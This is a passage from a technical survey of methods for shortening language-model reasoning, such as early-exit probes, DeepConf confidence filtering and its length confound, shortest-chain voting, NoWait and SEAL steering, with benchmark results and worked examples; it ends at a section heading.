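Mo and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion about stability. On their stored chains, they tested 3,520 rules that stop reasoning when trial answers agree. None met any of the three standards for accuracy and token savings set in advance, while DEER met all three. When each saved 28 per cent of tokens, the best agreement rule lost 6.0 points of accuracy and DEER lost 0.5.

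They trace the problem to the trial answers. When they interrupted a chain at the same point with two differently worded prompts, the answers differed 54 per cent of the time in the first tenth of the chain and 16 per cent of the time in the final third. The model often gives an early answer only because it is prompted for one, and the same prompt can produce that answer repeatedly. Requiring longer agreement helps only up to a point. When twelve equal answers were required, 216 chains stopped on an answer that the model would later have dropped. In 155 of those cases the model would have gone on to the right answer, and in 16 it would have abandoned a right answer.

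*Stop When Reasoning Converges* contains a similar result. With full reasoning chains, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had an average accuracy of 58.0 per cent across five benchmarks. Stopping when consecutive trial answers agreed removed 82 per cent of the tokens but lowered accuracy to 35.1 per cent. DEER removed 22 per cent of the tokens, with an accuracy of 57.9 per cent. The paper's own method, PUMA, prompts for trial answers only after a small additional model detects that the latest step repeats the previous one, and it stops only if those answers are confident and equal. It removed 36 per cent of the tokens, with an accuracy of 60.2 per cent.

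Two differences account for much of the apparent conflict with Lee and colleagues. DEER measures confidence in an answer, whereas the worst signal in Lee and colleagues' comparison was confidence in the text. The studies also differ in how much they try to save. Mo and colleagues accept a loss of a few points at most, but Lee and colleagues' best result at half the tokens is 15 points below full chains. When Lee and colleagues allowed 90 per cent of the tokens, entropy overtook stability (69.7 per cent against 69.0), and on GPQA it was already ahead at 80 per cent of the tokens. Answer probabilities therefore seem the better guide for modest savings, and stability is more useful when the budget forces a large loss.

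### TERMINATOR, a predictor trained on hidden states

The signals described so far each reduce the model's state to one number. In March 2026, two groups instead trained small networks, called probes, to predict from the model's hidden states whether it could stop reasoning.

Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026), in *TERMINATOR*, first looked for a sign of the answer in the token probabilities. Their measure of token confidence is

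C = −(1/20) Σ ln pₖ

where the sum runs over the 20 most probable tokens. The minus sign can make it look like a measure of uncertainty, but C is high when one token dominates, because the other 19 then have very small probabilities. If the top token has 0.981 and the others 0.001 each, C is about 6.6. If all 20 have 0.05, it is about 3.0.

One analysis averaged confidence across 3,200 reasoning chains from mathematics, science and programming, after aligning them at the point where the eventual final answer first appears. Confidence rises towards that point, spikes there and drops immediately afterwards, when the models tend to write "wait" or "but". Some of the spike may occur because the last tokens of a finished calculation are predictable. The spike cannot serve directly as a stopping rule, because it is indistinguishable from other fluctuations in a single chain and the averaging requires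 knowing where the answer is.

Nagle and colleagues therefore trained a probe, which consists of one extra layer, copied from the model's last layer, and a small classifier. At every token, the probe estimates the probability that the final answer has already appeared, and the chain ends when at least six of the latest ten estimates exceed 0.7. The training labels came from another language model, which searched about 110,000 chains per model for the first place where the reasoning arrives at the final answer. Like the ideal stopping points in OTBench, these places can be identified only in hindsight. They mark the model's own final answer, whether or not it is correct, so the probe learns to detect when the model's answer has stopped changing.

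The results for Qwen3-8B show how the savings shrink on harder problems:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, full chain | Accuracy, TERMINATOR | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 91.1% | 90.7% | 55% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 94.9% | 95.7% | 30% |
| AIME 2025 | 74.4% | 69.4% | 29% |
| GPQA | 58.0% | 55.7% | 14% |

On MATH-500, the probe usually stopped the chain six or seven tokens after the answer appeared, and the voting rule requires a delay of at least six. On AIME, about a third of the answers appeared in the last fifth of the chain, and for those the probe typically stopped the chain before the model reached the answer. This probably explains part of the 5-point loss. On GPQA, the probe tended to stop late, which protects accuracy but saves few tokens.

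Over the four benchmarks, the average loss was about 2 points for three of the four models and 6 points for Mistral's Ministral-3-8B. Nagle and colleagues report that TERMINATOR balances accuracy and length better than DEER, but their version of DEER did unusually badly. It cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 74.4 to 21.4 per cent. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, DEER lowered a larger Qwen3 model's score on the same problems only from 83.3 to 80.0 per cent.

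A trained probe is also less convenient than token confidence. Each model needs its own probe, and labelling the chains for one probe took about 1,400 GPU-hours. Transfer between subjects is also limited, as a probe trained only on programming problems shortened Qwen3-8B's GPQA chains by just 4 per cent.

### Early exit in "Reasoning Theater"

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied much larger models, mainly the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Their probe takes a learned weighted average of one layer's hidden states over all the tokens so far and turns it into probabilities for the four options of a multiple-choice question. The chain stops when one option's probability passes a threshold, and the probe's choice becomes the answer, so the model never has to write a trial answer.

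The probe was trained on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects that mostly test recall. With the probe's threshold set at 95 per cent, DeepSeek-R1 kept 97 per cent of its original accuracy on MMLU and used 68 per cent fewer tokens. If the full chains were right 90 per cent of the time, for example, accuracy would fall by 2.7 percentage points.

The same probe also worked on GPQA without retraining, but it saved fewer tokens because the questions were harder. It again kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy and saved 50 per cent of the tokens, but only with the threshold lowered to 80 per cent. The paper's abstract reports a larger gap between the datasets, with savings of up to 80 per cent on MMLU and 30 per cent on GPQA at "similar accuracy". The figures differ because each threshold gives a different trade-off, and a user with new questions would not know in advance which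 threshold keeps 97 per cent of the accuracy. For GPT-OSS-120B, Boppana and colleagues found that the probe was well calibrated on MMLU but overconfident on GPQA, so the same threshold was less reliable on GPQA.

Their savings on GPQA are still well above TERMINATOR's 14 per cent. One possible reason is that DeepSeek-R1 is far larger than Qwen3-8B and may settle on an answer earlier. Their probe also has an easier task, because it only picks one of four letters. It could not answer an AIME problem or write a program. For those tasks, the model itself has to produce the result after the chain stops.

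## DeepConf and the objection that its score measures length

Early exit works on a single chain. Token confidence is easier to use when a model writes many chains for the same problem, because the software only has to compare those chains with one another. A score that is too high on one problem and too low on the next can still rank the chains within each problem correctly.

### Majority voting

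In majority voting, also known as self-consistency, a model answers the same question many times and the most common final answer wins. The number of votes for an answer a is

V(a) = Σ I(aₜ = a)

Here aₜ is the final answer of chain t, and I is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they do not.

The vote can be right even when most chains are wrong. Suppose 40 of 100 chains reach the right answer and the other 60 are split evenly among twenty wrong answers. The right answer wins by 40 votes to 3. But if 45 of the wrong chains share one answer, that answer wins by 45 to 40, and sampling more chains makes this outcome more certain.

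*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compares the same Qwen3 models with thinking switched on and off, and finds that thinking makes a model's wrong answers more likely to match. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, two wrong answers to the same problem matched with probability 0.51 with thinking and 0.38 without. The probability was higher with thinking in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five benchmarks. Thinking also made wrong answers rarer, so voting was about as useful as it was without thinking. On MATH-500, voting closed about a quarter of the gap to perfect accuracy for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

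*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that voting took 511 extra chains per question, or 100 million extra tokens in total, to raise Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 68 to 82 per cent. The paper's method, DeepConf, tries to get more accuracy from fewer tokens by leaving weak chains out of the vote. Yichao Fu also led the earlier work on Dynasor-CoT.

### How DeepConf scores, filters and stops chains

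TERMINATOR takes its measure of token confidence from DeepConf, which computes it from the 20 most probable next tokens. The measure is high when one of these tokens is much more probable than the others. At each position in the chain, DeepConf averages the measure over the latest 2,048 tokens. The lowest of these averages is the chain's score.

Fu and colleagues chose the lowest window because an average over the whole chain can hide a stretch where the reasoning broke down. They describe sharp drops in confidence around repeated words such as "wait" and "however", and argue that these drops disrupt the reasoning and lead to later errors. They also tested the mean of the lowest tenth of the windows and the mean over the last 2,048 tokens, which they call "tail confidence".

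When the chains are complete, DeepConf keeps the top 10 or the top 90 per cent by score and multiplies each remaining vote by its chain's score. The weighting alone has almost no effect on accuracy. Over 23 pairs of model and benchmark, plain voting with 512 chains averaged 83.0 per cent, as did voting weighted by each chain's lowest window confidence. If the scores for a problem lie between 14 and 16, the weakest chain's vote still counts seven eighths as much as the strongest's. Keeping only the top tenth, about 51 chains, raised the average to 84.4 per cent.

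DeepConf saves tokens by rejecting chains before they finish. For each new problem, the model first writes 16 complete warm-up chains, whose scores set a threshold. The top tenth of these chains would pass the threshold in the strict version, DeepConf-low, and the top nine tenths would pass in DeepConf-high. DeepConf then stops any further chain as soon as its average confidence over the latest 2,048 tokens falls below the threshold, and excludes that chain from the vote. The chain could not have passed later, because its score is its lowest window average, which cannot rise as the chain grows. Sampling ends when one answer has 95 per cent of the weighted vote, or at 512 chains.

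DEER uses confidence in the opposite way, stopping a chain when confidence is high and keeping its answer.

### Results from 8 to 120 billion parameters

The experiments used five models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and "DeepSeek-8B", a version of Qwen3-8B distilled from a later release of DeepSeek-R1. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond and problems from three mathematics contests, AIME (2024 and 2025), HMMT (2025) and BRUMO (2025). For each problem, Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 chains and repeatedly drew samples of 512 from them.

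DeepConf's best-known result is 99.9 per cent on AIME 2025, which GPT-OSS-120B reached when only the tenth of chains with the highest tail confidence voted. Plain voting reached 97.0 per cent and a single chain 91.8 per cent. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the gain over plain voting is less than one problem. This version also saves no tokens, because every chain runs to its end.

The version that stops chains early does save tokens. These are some of the results for DeepConf-low, compared with a majority vote over 512 complete chains:

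| Model and benchmark | Majority vote | DeepConf-low | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 92.5% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 77.6% | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 80.0% | 86.5% | 61% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.5% | 78.1% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 80.1% | 80.2% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA Diamond | 72.2% | 73.0% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.9% | 85% |
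| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 92.0% | 76% |

Much of the saving comes from ending the sampling once the chains agree. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, stopping weak chains cut the tokens by 30 per cent, and adding the agreement rule brought the cut to 67 per cent. With DeepConf-high, the figures were 3 and 56 per cent. Plain majority voting could also stop when the chains agree, but the baseline in these results always generates all 512 chains.

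The accuracy gains are concentrated in one model, DeepSeek-8B. In an appendix, Fu and colleagues compare the best accuracy reached with any number of chains for 20 combinations of model and mathematics benchmark. Keeping only the top tenth of chains, ranked by the confidence of their least confident window, raised accuracy in 12 combinations and lowered it in 8. The changes ranged from −4.7 to +9.4 points and averaged +1.2. The four combinations with DeepSeek-8B gained 5.3 points on average, so the other sixteen gained only about 0.2. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to problems where the most confident chains agree on a wrong answer.

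They did not compare DeepConf with simply keeping the shortest chains, although they cite a paper that found shorter chains to be more accurate.

### Shorter chains are more often correct

That paper is by Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*. Four models wrote 20 chains for each problem, and the researchers compared the accuracy of the longest, a random and the shortest chain. The averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 are:

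| Model | Longest | Random | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 28.9% | 47.7% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37.8% | 55.5% | 60.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.7% | 68.9% | 71.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 58.9% | 78.2% | 83.3% |

Hassid and colleagues left out chains that had not finished thinking at the 32,768-token limit, so failures at the limit do not explain the pattern. On GPQA Diamond, the shortest chain's advantage over a random one was smaller, at most 4 points, and it disappeared for DeepSeek-R1.

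Hard problems still need longer chains. Hassid and colleagues divided the mathematics problems into three equal groups by difficulty. The distilled 32-billion-parameter model's correct chains averaged 4,900 tokens in the easiest group and 14,400 in the hardest. Its wrong chains were longer than its correct ones in every group, but the gap shrank from 8,800 tokens in the easiest group to 1,400 in the hardest. On the hardest third of GPQA, correct chains were slightly longer than wrong ones for three of the four models. Length is therefore most informative on problems that the model usually solves, where voting has the least room for improvement.

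They turned the finding into a voting method that starts several chains in parallel, stops them all once the first three have finished thinking, and takes the majority answer from those three. With up to ten chains, the method beat ordinary majority voting at every compute budget tested on the mathematics benchmarks and finished up to 33 per cent sooner. It needs no token probabilities. Users of closed models could apply the same idea when choosing among finished answers, since the bill shows how many reasoning tokens each answer used.

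The pattern also holds for much smaller models. *ShorterBetter* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's wrong responses were on average 5,541 tokens longer than its correct responses to the same problem. A confidence score that falls with length would therefore pick out correct responses even if it contained no other information about whether they were correct.

### Mallappa's audit

In October 2026, Mallappa tested DeepConf's score for this effect in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* The distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 16 chains of at most 8,192 tokens for each of 500 problems, 200 from MATH-500 and 300 from GSM8K. The 8,000 chains came to 22 million tokens, which one consumer graphics card generated in 84 minutes.

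| | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens per chain | 3,761 | 2,081 |
| Chains that hit the token limit | 17.7% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy of a single chain | 78.6% | 86.2% |
| Majority vote of 16 chains | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| At least one correct chain | 92.5% | 98.0% |
| Problems with both correct and wrong answers | 31 | 96 |

The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct chain has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one from the same problem. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Mallappa averaged AUROC over the problems with both correct and wrong answers, and excluded chains without an answer, which any method could reject. Comparing chains only within a problem keeps differences in difficulty between problems from influencing the result.

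Mallappa subtracted each problem's average from both the score and the logarithm of the chain's length, then fitted a straight line to predict the score from the log length. The AUROC of the residuals, the part of the score the line doesn't predict, shows whether the score contains useful information beyond length.

| Ranking | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest chain first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
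| DeepConf's lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| DeepConf's lowest window, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

On MATH-500, length outperformed DeepConf's score by 0.130 (95 per cent interval 0.019 to 0.257). On GSM8K, the two were nearly equal. With the effect of length removed, DeepConf's score was at chance on both. The MATH-500 interval is wide (0.372 to 0.607) because the calculation includes only 31 problems, so it does not rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The GSM8K interval is narrower (0.463 to 0.575) and provides stronger evidence.

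### Why the lowest window falls as a chain grows

The minimum of many values is usually lower than the minimum of a few. A single die averages 3.5, but the lower of two dice averages about 2.5 and the lowest of ten about 1.2, although all the dice are the same. A chain of 2,048 tokens has one window. A chain of 6,144 tokens has 4,097 overlapping windows, so it has many more chances to include one with a low average.

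If each token's confidence varied independently of its neighbours, averaging over 2,048 tokens would make this effect negligible. The averages would fluctuate about 45 times less than the single values (45 is roughly the square root of 2,048), so all windows would have nearly the same average, and the minimum would hardly depend on the number of windows.

However, confidence does not vary independently from one token to the next. Mallappa measured how much of the variation in confidence along a chain comes from slow changes and how much from fast ones. Most of it comes from slow drifts, in which confidence stays somewhat high or low for hundreds or thousands of tokens. Averaging over a long window smooths out fast changes but not these drifts, so window averages differ substantially from one part of a chain to another. A longer chain is therefore likely to have a lower minimum window average.

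Mallappa checked this explanation by computing the score twice on chains of at least 6,144 tokens, once from the first 2,048 tokens and once from the first 6,144. Both values come from the same chain, so differences between good and bad chains cannot affect the comparison. The score fell by 0.74 on MATH-500 and by 0.40 on GSM8K.

Mallappa altered each confidence signal in two ways to find where the fall comes from. Shuffling the tokens' confidence values keeps every value but removes the slow drift, and the fall shrank to 0.15. The second method, phase randomisation, splits the signal into waves of different frequencies and shifts each wave by a random amount without changing its strength. The resulting signal drifts as strongly as the original, but its low points no longer match anything in the text. Its score fell by 1.10 on MATH-500 and 0.75 on GSM8K, more than the original signal's score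 did. Drift alone can therefore produce the fall, without any breakdown in the reasoning.

*U-Space* (2026) describes a related experiment on other uncertainty scores. The experiment keeps the question and answer fixed and pads the reasoning with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Some scores rise with the padding and others fall, depending on how they combine the tokens.

The explanation fits MATH-500 better than GSM8K. Among correct MATH-500 chains, the rank correlation with length was −0.50 for the lowest window but only −0.08 for mean confidence, so nearly all of the dependence came from taking the minimum. On GSM8K, 75 per cent of the answered chains were shorter than 2,048 tokens. A chain that short has only one window, so its score is its mean confidence. Mean confidence on GSM8K itself fell with length (−0.50), which must have some other cause. Even on MATH-500, 44 per cent of the answered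 chains were shorter than the window.

### Dips at "Wait"

Hesitation words might be that reason. Mallappa averaged confidence around words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" and found that it drops sharply, to about 1.3 standard deviations below the chain's mean on MATH-500 and 1.0 on GSM8K, then recovers over about 50 tokens. This agrees with Fu and colleagues' description, but the dip has the same shape in correct and wrong chains, so a single dip doesn't indicate an error.

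Wrong chains contain slightly more of these words than correct ones, 6.7 per thousand tokens against 5.8 on MATH-500 and 7.7 against 6.9 on GSM8K. This difference has a tiny effect on a 2,048-token average. If confidence recovers steadily over 50 tokens, one dip on MATH-500 lowers the average by about 0.016 standard deviations, and the two extra dips in a wrong chain's window lower it by about 0.03.

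A shorter window reacts more strongly to such dips. On MATH-500, an average that weights roughly the last 256 tokens most heavily raised the AUROC from 0.585 to 0.684, which is still below the AUROC for length. On GSM8K, none of the other windows beat DeepConf's.

One weak signal remained after the effect of length was removed. Confidence changes more from one token to the next in wrong chains than in correct ones. A score based on these changes still had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both benchmarks, but adding it to length did not improve the ranking.

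Removing the effect of length from a confidence score may also remove some genuine uncertainty. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, found that length predicts errors in models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, even after they adjusted for difficulty. They link this to "forking tokens", high-entropy points such as "maybe" or "wait" where the text could go in several directions. Chains with more of these tokens are usually longer, and the number of them also predicts errors. If uncertainty makes a model write more, length and confidence partly measure the same thing.

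Althoubi interprets the same link in the opposite direction, concluding that counts of hesitation words work only because longer chains contain more of them. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, such a count had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 once the effect of length was removed. Neither result shows whether uncertainty or length comes first. The order matters little for choosing chains, because length takes no extra computation and a confidence score is worth computing only if it adds information beyond length.

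### Fewer chains or shorter ones

Mallappa also tested how filtering the chains by score affects the final vote. Keeping between 6 and 75 per cent of the chains gave accuracies of 89.0 to 92.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 92.0 for the full vote, and 87.7 to 93.3 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 91.0. No score helped consistently. This was almost inevitable on MATH-500, where at least one chain was correct for 92.5 per cent of the problems, so even a perfect choice among the chains would have gained only one problem in 200. On GSM8K, a perfect choice would have gained 21 problems out of 300.

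To test early stopping, Mallappa replayed the finished chains. Four warm-up chains per problem set the baseline, and a rule could stop any of the other twelve. One rule was DeepConf's threshold on average confidence over 2,048 tokens. Another was CUSUM, a standard test for a lasting drop in a noisy signal. It adds up the shortfalls below the baseline and resets when confidence recovers. The simplest alternative was to sample fewer chains and let them all finish.

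Sampling fewer chains gave 90.0 per cent accuracy on MATH-500 with half the compute of 16 full chains, while the best rule for stopping chains early gave 88.4 per cent. With 70 per cent of the compute, sampling fewer chains gave 90.8 per cent, CUSUM 89.4 and DeepConf's window 88.7. On GSM8K, all of these methods were within 0.6 points of one another at 40 to 70 per cent of the compute. The gaps on MATH-500 are three or four problems, too few to show that stopping chains early is worse, but there is no sign that it is better.

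Cutting every chain at the same fixed length on all problems did far worse, even though shorter chains are more often correct than longer ones for the same problem. On a hard problem, a fixed cap can remove all the chains that would have reached the answer.

### Does the objection hold for larger models?

Mallappa limits the conclusion to this one small model and two fairly easy benchmarks, while DeepConf's reported gains come from larger models and harder problems. With DeepSeek-8B, for example, DeepConf exceeded the best accuracy that plain voting reached with any number of chains up to 512, so sampling fewer chains could not have matched it.

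Both conditions for the length effect probably hold at that scale. Hassid and colleagues found that shorter chains were more accurate on three of the benchmarks used to test DeepConf. The chains in DeepConf's tests are also much longer than those in Mallappa's data, so the lowest window's confidence has far more room to fall. Dividing Fu and colleagues' token totals by the number of chains gives about 13,000 tokens per chain for Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024 and 23,000 for DeepSeek-8B.

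But the minimum cannot explain DeepConf's largest gains. On HMMT 2025, plain voting with DeepSeek-8B scored 69.6 per cent. Keeping only the tenth of chains whose lowest-window confidence was highest raised this to 79.0. Ranking chains by tail confidence gave 83.9, and by mean confidence over the whole chain 84.3, though neither measure takes a minimum. Both might still follow length for another reason, as mean confidence did on GSM8K, but neither Fu and colleagues nor Mallappa tested that on these models.

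Other researchers have tried DeepConf's scores on larger models, with mixed results. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) measured the same within-problem AUROC for five models of 9 to 120 billion parameters on four hard benchmarks. Over the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the AUROC averaged 0.49 for the mean confidence of the lowest tenth of windows, which is similar to DeepConf's main score, and 0.57 for tail confidence. With GPT-OSS-120B, tail confidence reached 0.73 on HMMT and 0.70 on AIME 2025, where Fu and colleagues had their best-known result. With Ministral3-14B, both scores were well below 0.5 on every benchmark, which means the model was usually more confident in its wrong chains than in its correct ones.

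Iwase and colleagues had more success with a signal that doesn't use probabilities. They cut each chain after three quarters of its length, had the model write the rest again and checked whether the answer stayed the same. GPT-OSS-120B repeated 88 per cent of its correct answers on HMMT but only 48 per cent of its wrong ones. The signal had an average AUROC of 0.69, though it requires extra tokens for every chain.

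Althoubi tested weighted voting without DeepConf's filter, using eight chains per problem and eight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Weighted voting was not significantly better than plain voting in any of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and it chose the same answer as plain voting in 98.5 per cent of cases. Weighting without a filter also made no difference in Fu and colleagues' own averages.

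*Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026), which presents a rival method, reports results more favourable to filtering. On average, its method beat majority voting by 5.4 per cent but DeepConf's tail confidence with a 10 per cent filter by only 1.7 per cent. This implies that DeepConf beat majority voting by nearly 4 per cent.

A fixed summary such as the lowest window may also miss information in the full sequence. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as Mallappa, with 128 chains per question. DeepConf's scores barely changed the majority vote, but a small neural network trained on the last 2,048 confidence values improved it. For shorter chains, the network may have learned length, because the padding that fills the missing positions reveals it. However,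 even among chains that filled all 2,048 positions, correct and wrong ones formed distinct clusters in the network's internal representation. Those clusters mix chains from different questions, so they may partly reflect question difficulty.

Mallappa and Althoubi both recommend reporting a length baseline beside any new confidence score. This check would be equally useful for ReBalance's stepwise confidence. It would need no new sampling for DeepConf, because Fu and colleagues' 4,096 chains per problem already come with their lengths. The same within-problem comparison on those chains would show how much of the gain for DeepSeek-8B remains after controlling for length.

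## NoWait and SEAL, which suppress hesitation

Mallappa found that confidence dips at words such as "Wait" in both correct and wrong chains. Two methods from 2025, NoWait and SEAL, try to suppress this hesitation without measuring the model's confidence. NoWait forbids the words. SEAL changes the model's hidden states so that it is more likely to continue calculating than to check its work or start again. Both intervene in the same way throughout the chain, whether or not the hesitation would have been useful.

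### A ban on seventeen words

In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) chose the words for NoWait to suppress by looking for the most frequent words that signal reflection in 32 runs of QwQ-32B on AIME 2025. They write that they chose 15, but the printed list has 17. It includes signs of doubt such as "hmm", "maybe" and "wait", words for checking or changing course such as "verify" and "alternatively", and everyday words such as "any", "but", "now" and "oh".

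A model's vocabulary usually has several tokens for one word, such as "wait", "Wait" and "WAIT". So for each new model, the researchers search the vocabulary for every token that contains a listed word, then remove false matches by hand, such as "Ohio" for "oh", "know" for "now" and "many" for "any".

During generation, NoWait sets the logits of the listed tokens to a large negative value, so their probabilities drop to practically zero. This bans a word like "alternatively" for the whole chain, even where the model would otherwise give it a high probability. The switching penalty described earlier only divides the word's odds by about 20, and only near the start of a thought.

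The model can still check its work using other words. In one example, Qwen3-32B solves a competition problem under the ban, discards a false root and verifies the solution in both original equations. Without the ban, it works through essentially the same algebra five times.

The table gives accuracy in per cent without and with the ban, averaged over five runs:

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Reduction in length |
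|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 | 73.3 → 71.3 | 66.7 → 68.0 | 16–31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0 | 70.0 → 69.3 | 59.3 → 62.7 | 23–29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 | 81.3 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 64.4 | 13–16% |

Accuracy rose by 1.2 points on average. On AIME, a change of 2 points amounts to three of 150 attempts, so most of the individual changes could be due to chance. The 51 per cent reduction in the paper's abstract comes from Kimi-VL, a model that reasons about images, whose accuracy fell by 1.8 to 7.3 points on four benchmarks.

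*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the ban harms these models so little. In 84 to 89 per cent of the chains written by three 32-billion-parameter models, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but proposed it about five to nine times. Most of the hesitation after an answer therefore did not change the answer.

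Wang, Feng and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, which Alibaba trained by distillation. Their scores fell by more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025, a worse result than for Qwen3-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers conclude that distilled models depend on the banned words to structure their reasoning, and they call this underthinking. But the distilled models were also smaller than Qwen3-32B, so size could explain some of the difference.

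### How a steering vector works

NoWait changes the scores of particular words at the end of each pass. Steering acts earlier in the pass by adding a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the model's hidden state.

Suppose that hidden states had only two numbers instead of thousands. A researcher records the state at three points where the model went on calculating, and finds (4, 1), (5, 0) and (6, 2). At three points where it hesitated, the states are (1, 3), (2, 4) and (3, 2). The averages are (5, 1) and (2, 3), and the steering vector is the difference between them:

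S = (5, 1) − (2, 3) = (3, −2)

During generation, SEAL replaces each chosen hidden state H with H + αS, where α sets the strength. Suppose the model is in the state (2, 3) and is choosing between "Wait" and "So". Let the logit of "Wait" be half the second number minus half the first, and the logit of "So" be its negative. The logits are then 0.5 and −0.5, so "Wait" has a probability of 73 per cent. With α = 1, the state moves to (5, 1), the logits become −2 and 2, and the probability of "Wait" drops to 2 per cent. With α = 0.5, it drops to 18 per cent.

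The vector moves every state by the same amount, including states that did not need it. A model already at (5, 1) ends up at (8, −1), where "Wait" has a probability of about 0.01 per cent. If the last step contained an error, the model is even less likely to stop and look for it. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) similarly criticizes steering that only pushes a model away from overthinking, without a target, because it can push the model into underthinking.

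In this example, steering has the same effect as a fixed penalty on "Wait" and a fixed bonus for "So", because the logits are sums. In practice, researchers usually steer at a middle or late layer. The remaining layers then transform the shifted state in ways that depend on the context, and that state can also affect later tokens, so one shift can influence a whole step. Reversing the sign of the vector reverses the effect. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), adding a vector for backtracking made distilled DeepSeek-R1 models backtrack more often, and subtracting it made them backtrack less often.

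### SEAL: from checking to calculating

In *SEAL*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) build their vector from chains that the model writes for 1,000 training problems from MATH. They split the chains into steps at blank lines and use a list of words and phrases to sort the steps into three types. A step is a transition (a change of approach) if it starts with "Alternatively" or contains a phrase such as "another method". It is a reflection (a check) if it starts with "Wait" or contains a phrase such as "make sure". Every other step is execution, the ordinary work of solving the problem.

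For each step, the researchers record the hidden state at the blank line that separates it from its neighbour. In a two-dimensional plot of these states from layer 20 of the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, execution steps hardly overlap with the others, while reflections and transitions lie closer together. SEAL therefore combines reflections and transitions into one group:

S = average state of execution steps − average state of reflection and transition steps

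While the model solves a new problem, the software adds S with α = 1 at every blank line, at layer 20 for the distilled models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and at layer 55 for QwQ-32B-Preview. One addition per step takes almost no time.

The paper's headline gain of 11 points depends on how the model picks its tokens. In the main experiments it always took the most probable one, while an appendix repeats the test with sampling at a temperature of 0.6. On MATH-500, accuracy without and with SEAL was:

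| Model | Most probable token | Tokens saved | Sampling | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67.0 → 78.0% | 30% | 79.9 → 81.6% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.8 → 89.4% | 21% | 89.7 → 91.3% | 19% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview / QwQ-32B | 90.4 → 91.0% | 19% | 91.1 → 92.5% | 13% |

For the smallest model, sampling alone raised accuracy by 12.9 points, more than SEAL did. Chen, Zhang and colleagues write that SEAL prevents endless cycles of rechecking. Sampling also avoids these loops, so much of SEAL's 11-point gain, like some of DEER's, probably comes from escaping them. With sampling, SEAL's gain is 1.4 to 1.7 points.

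The results on programming are stronger. With sampling, the steering vector from mathematics problems raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 49.7 to 56.3 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 76.2 to 82.8 per cent for QwQ-32B. Lowering the logits of reflection and transition words produced most of the same gain, reaching 53.8 and 81.5 per cent. The argument for steering over word penalties is that a penalised model expresses hesitation in other words, such as "let me double-check", and the researchers counted more of these reworded steps after the penalty.

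SEAL also tested a vector that weakens execution. This vector lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 85.8 to 65.0 per cent, so the direction of the shift matters.

### Manifold Steering

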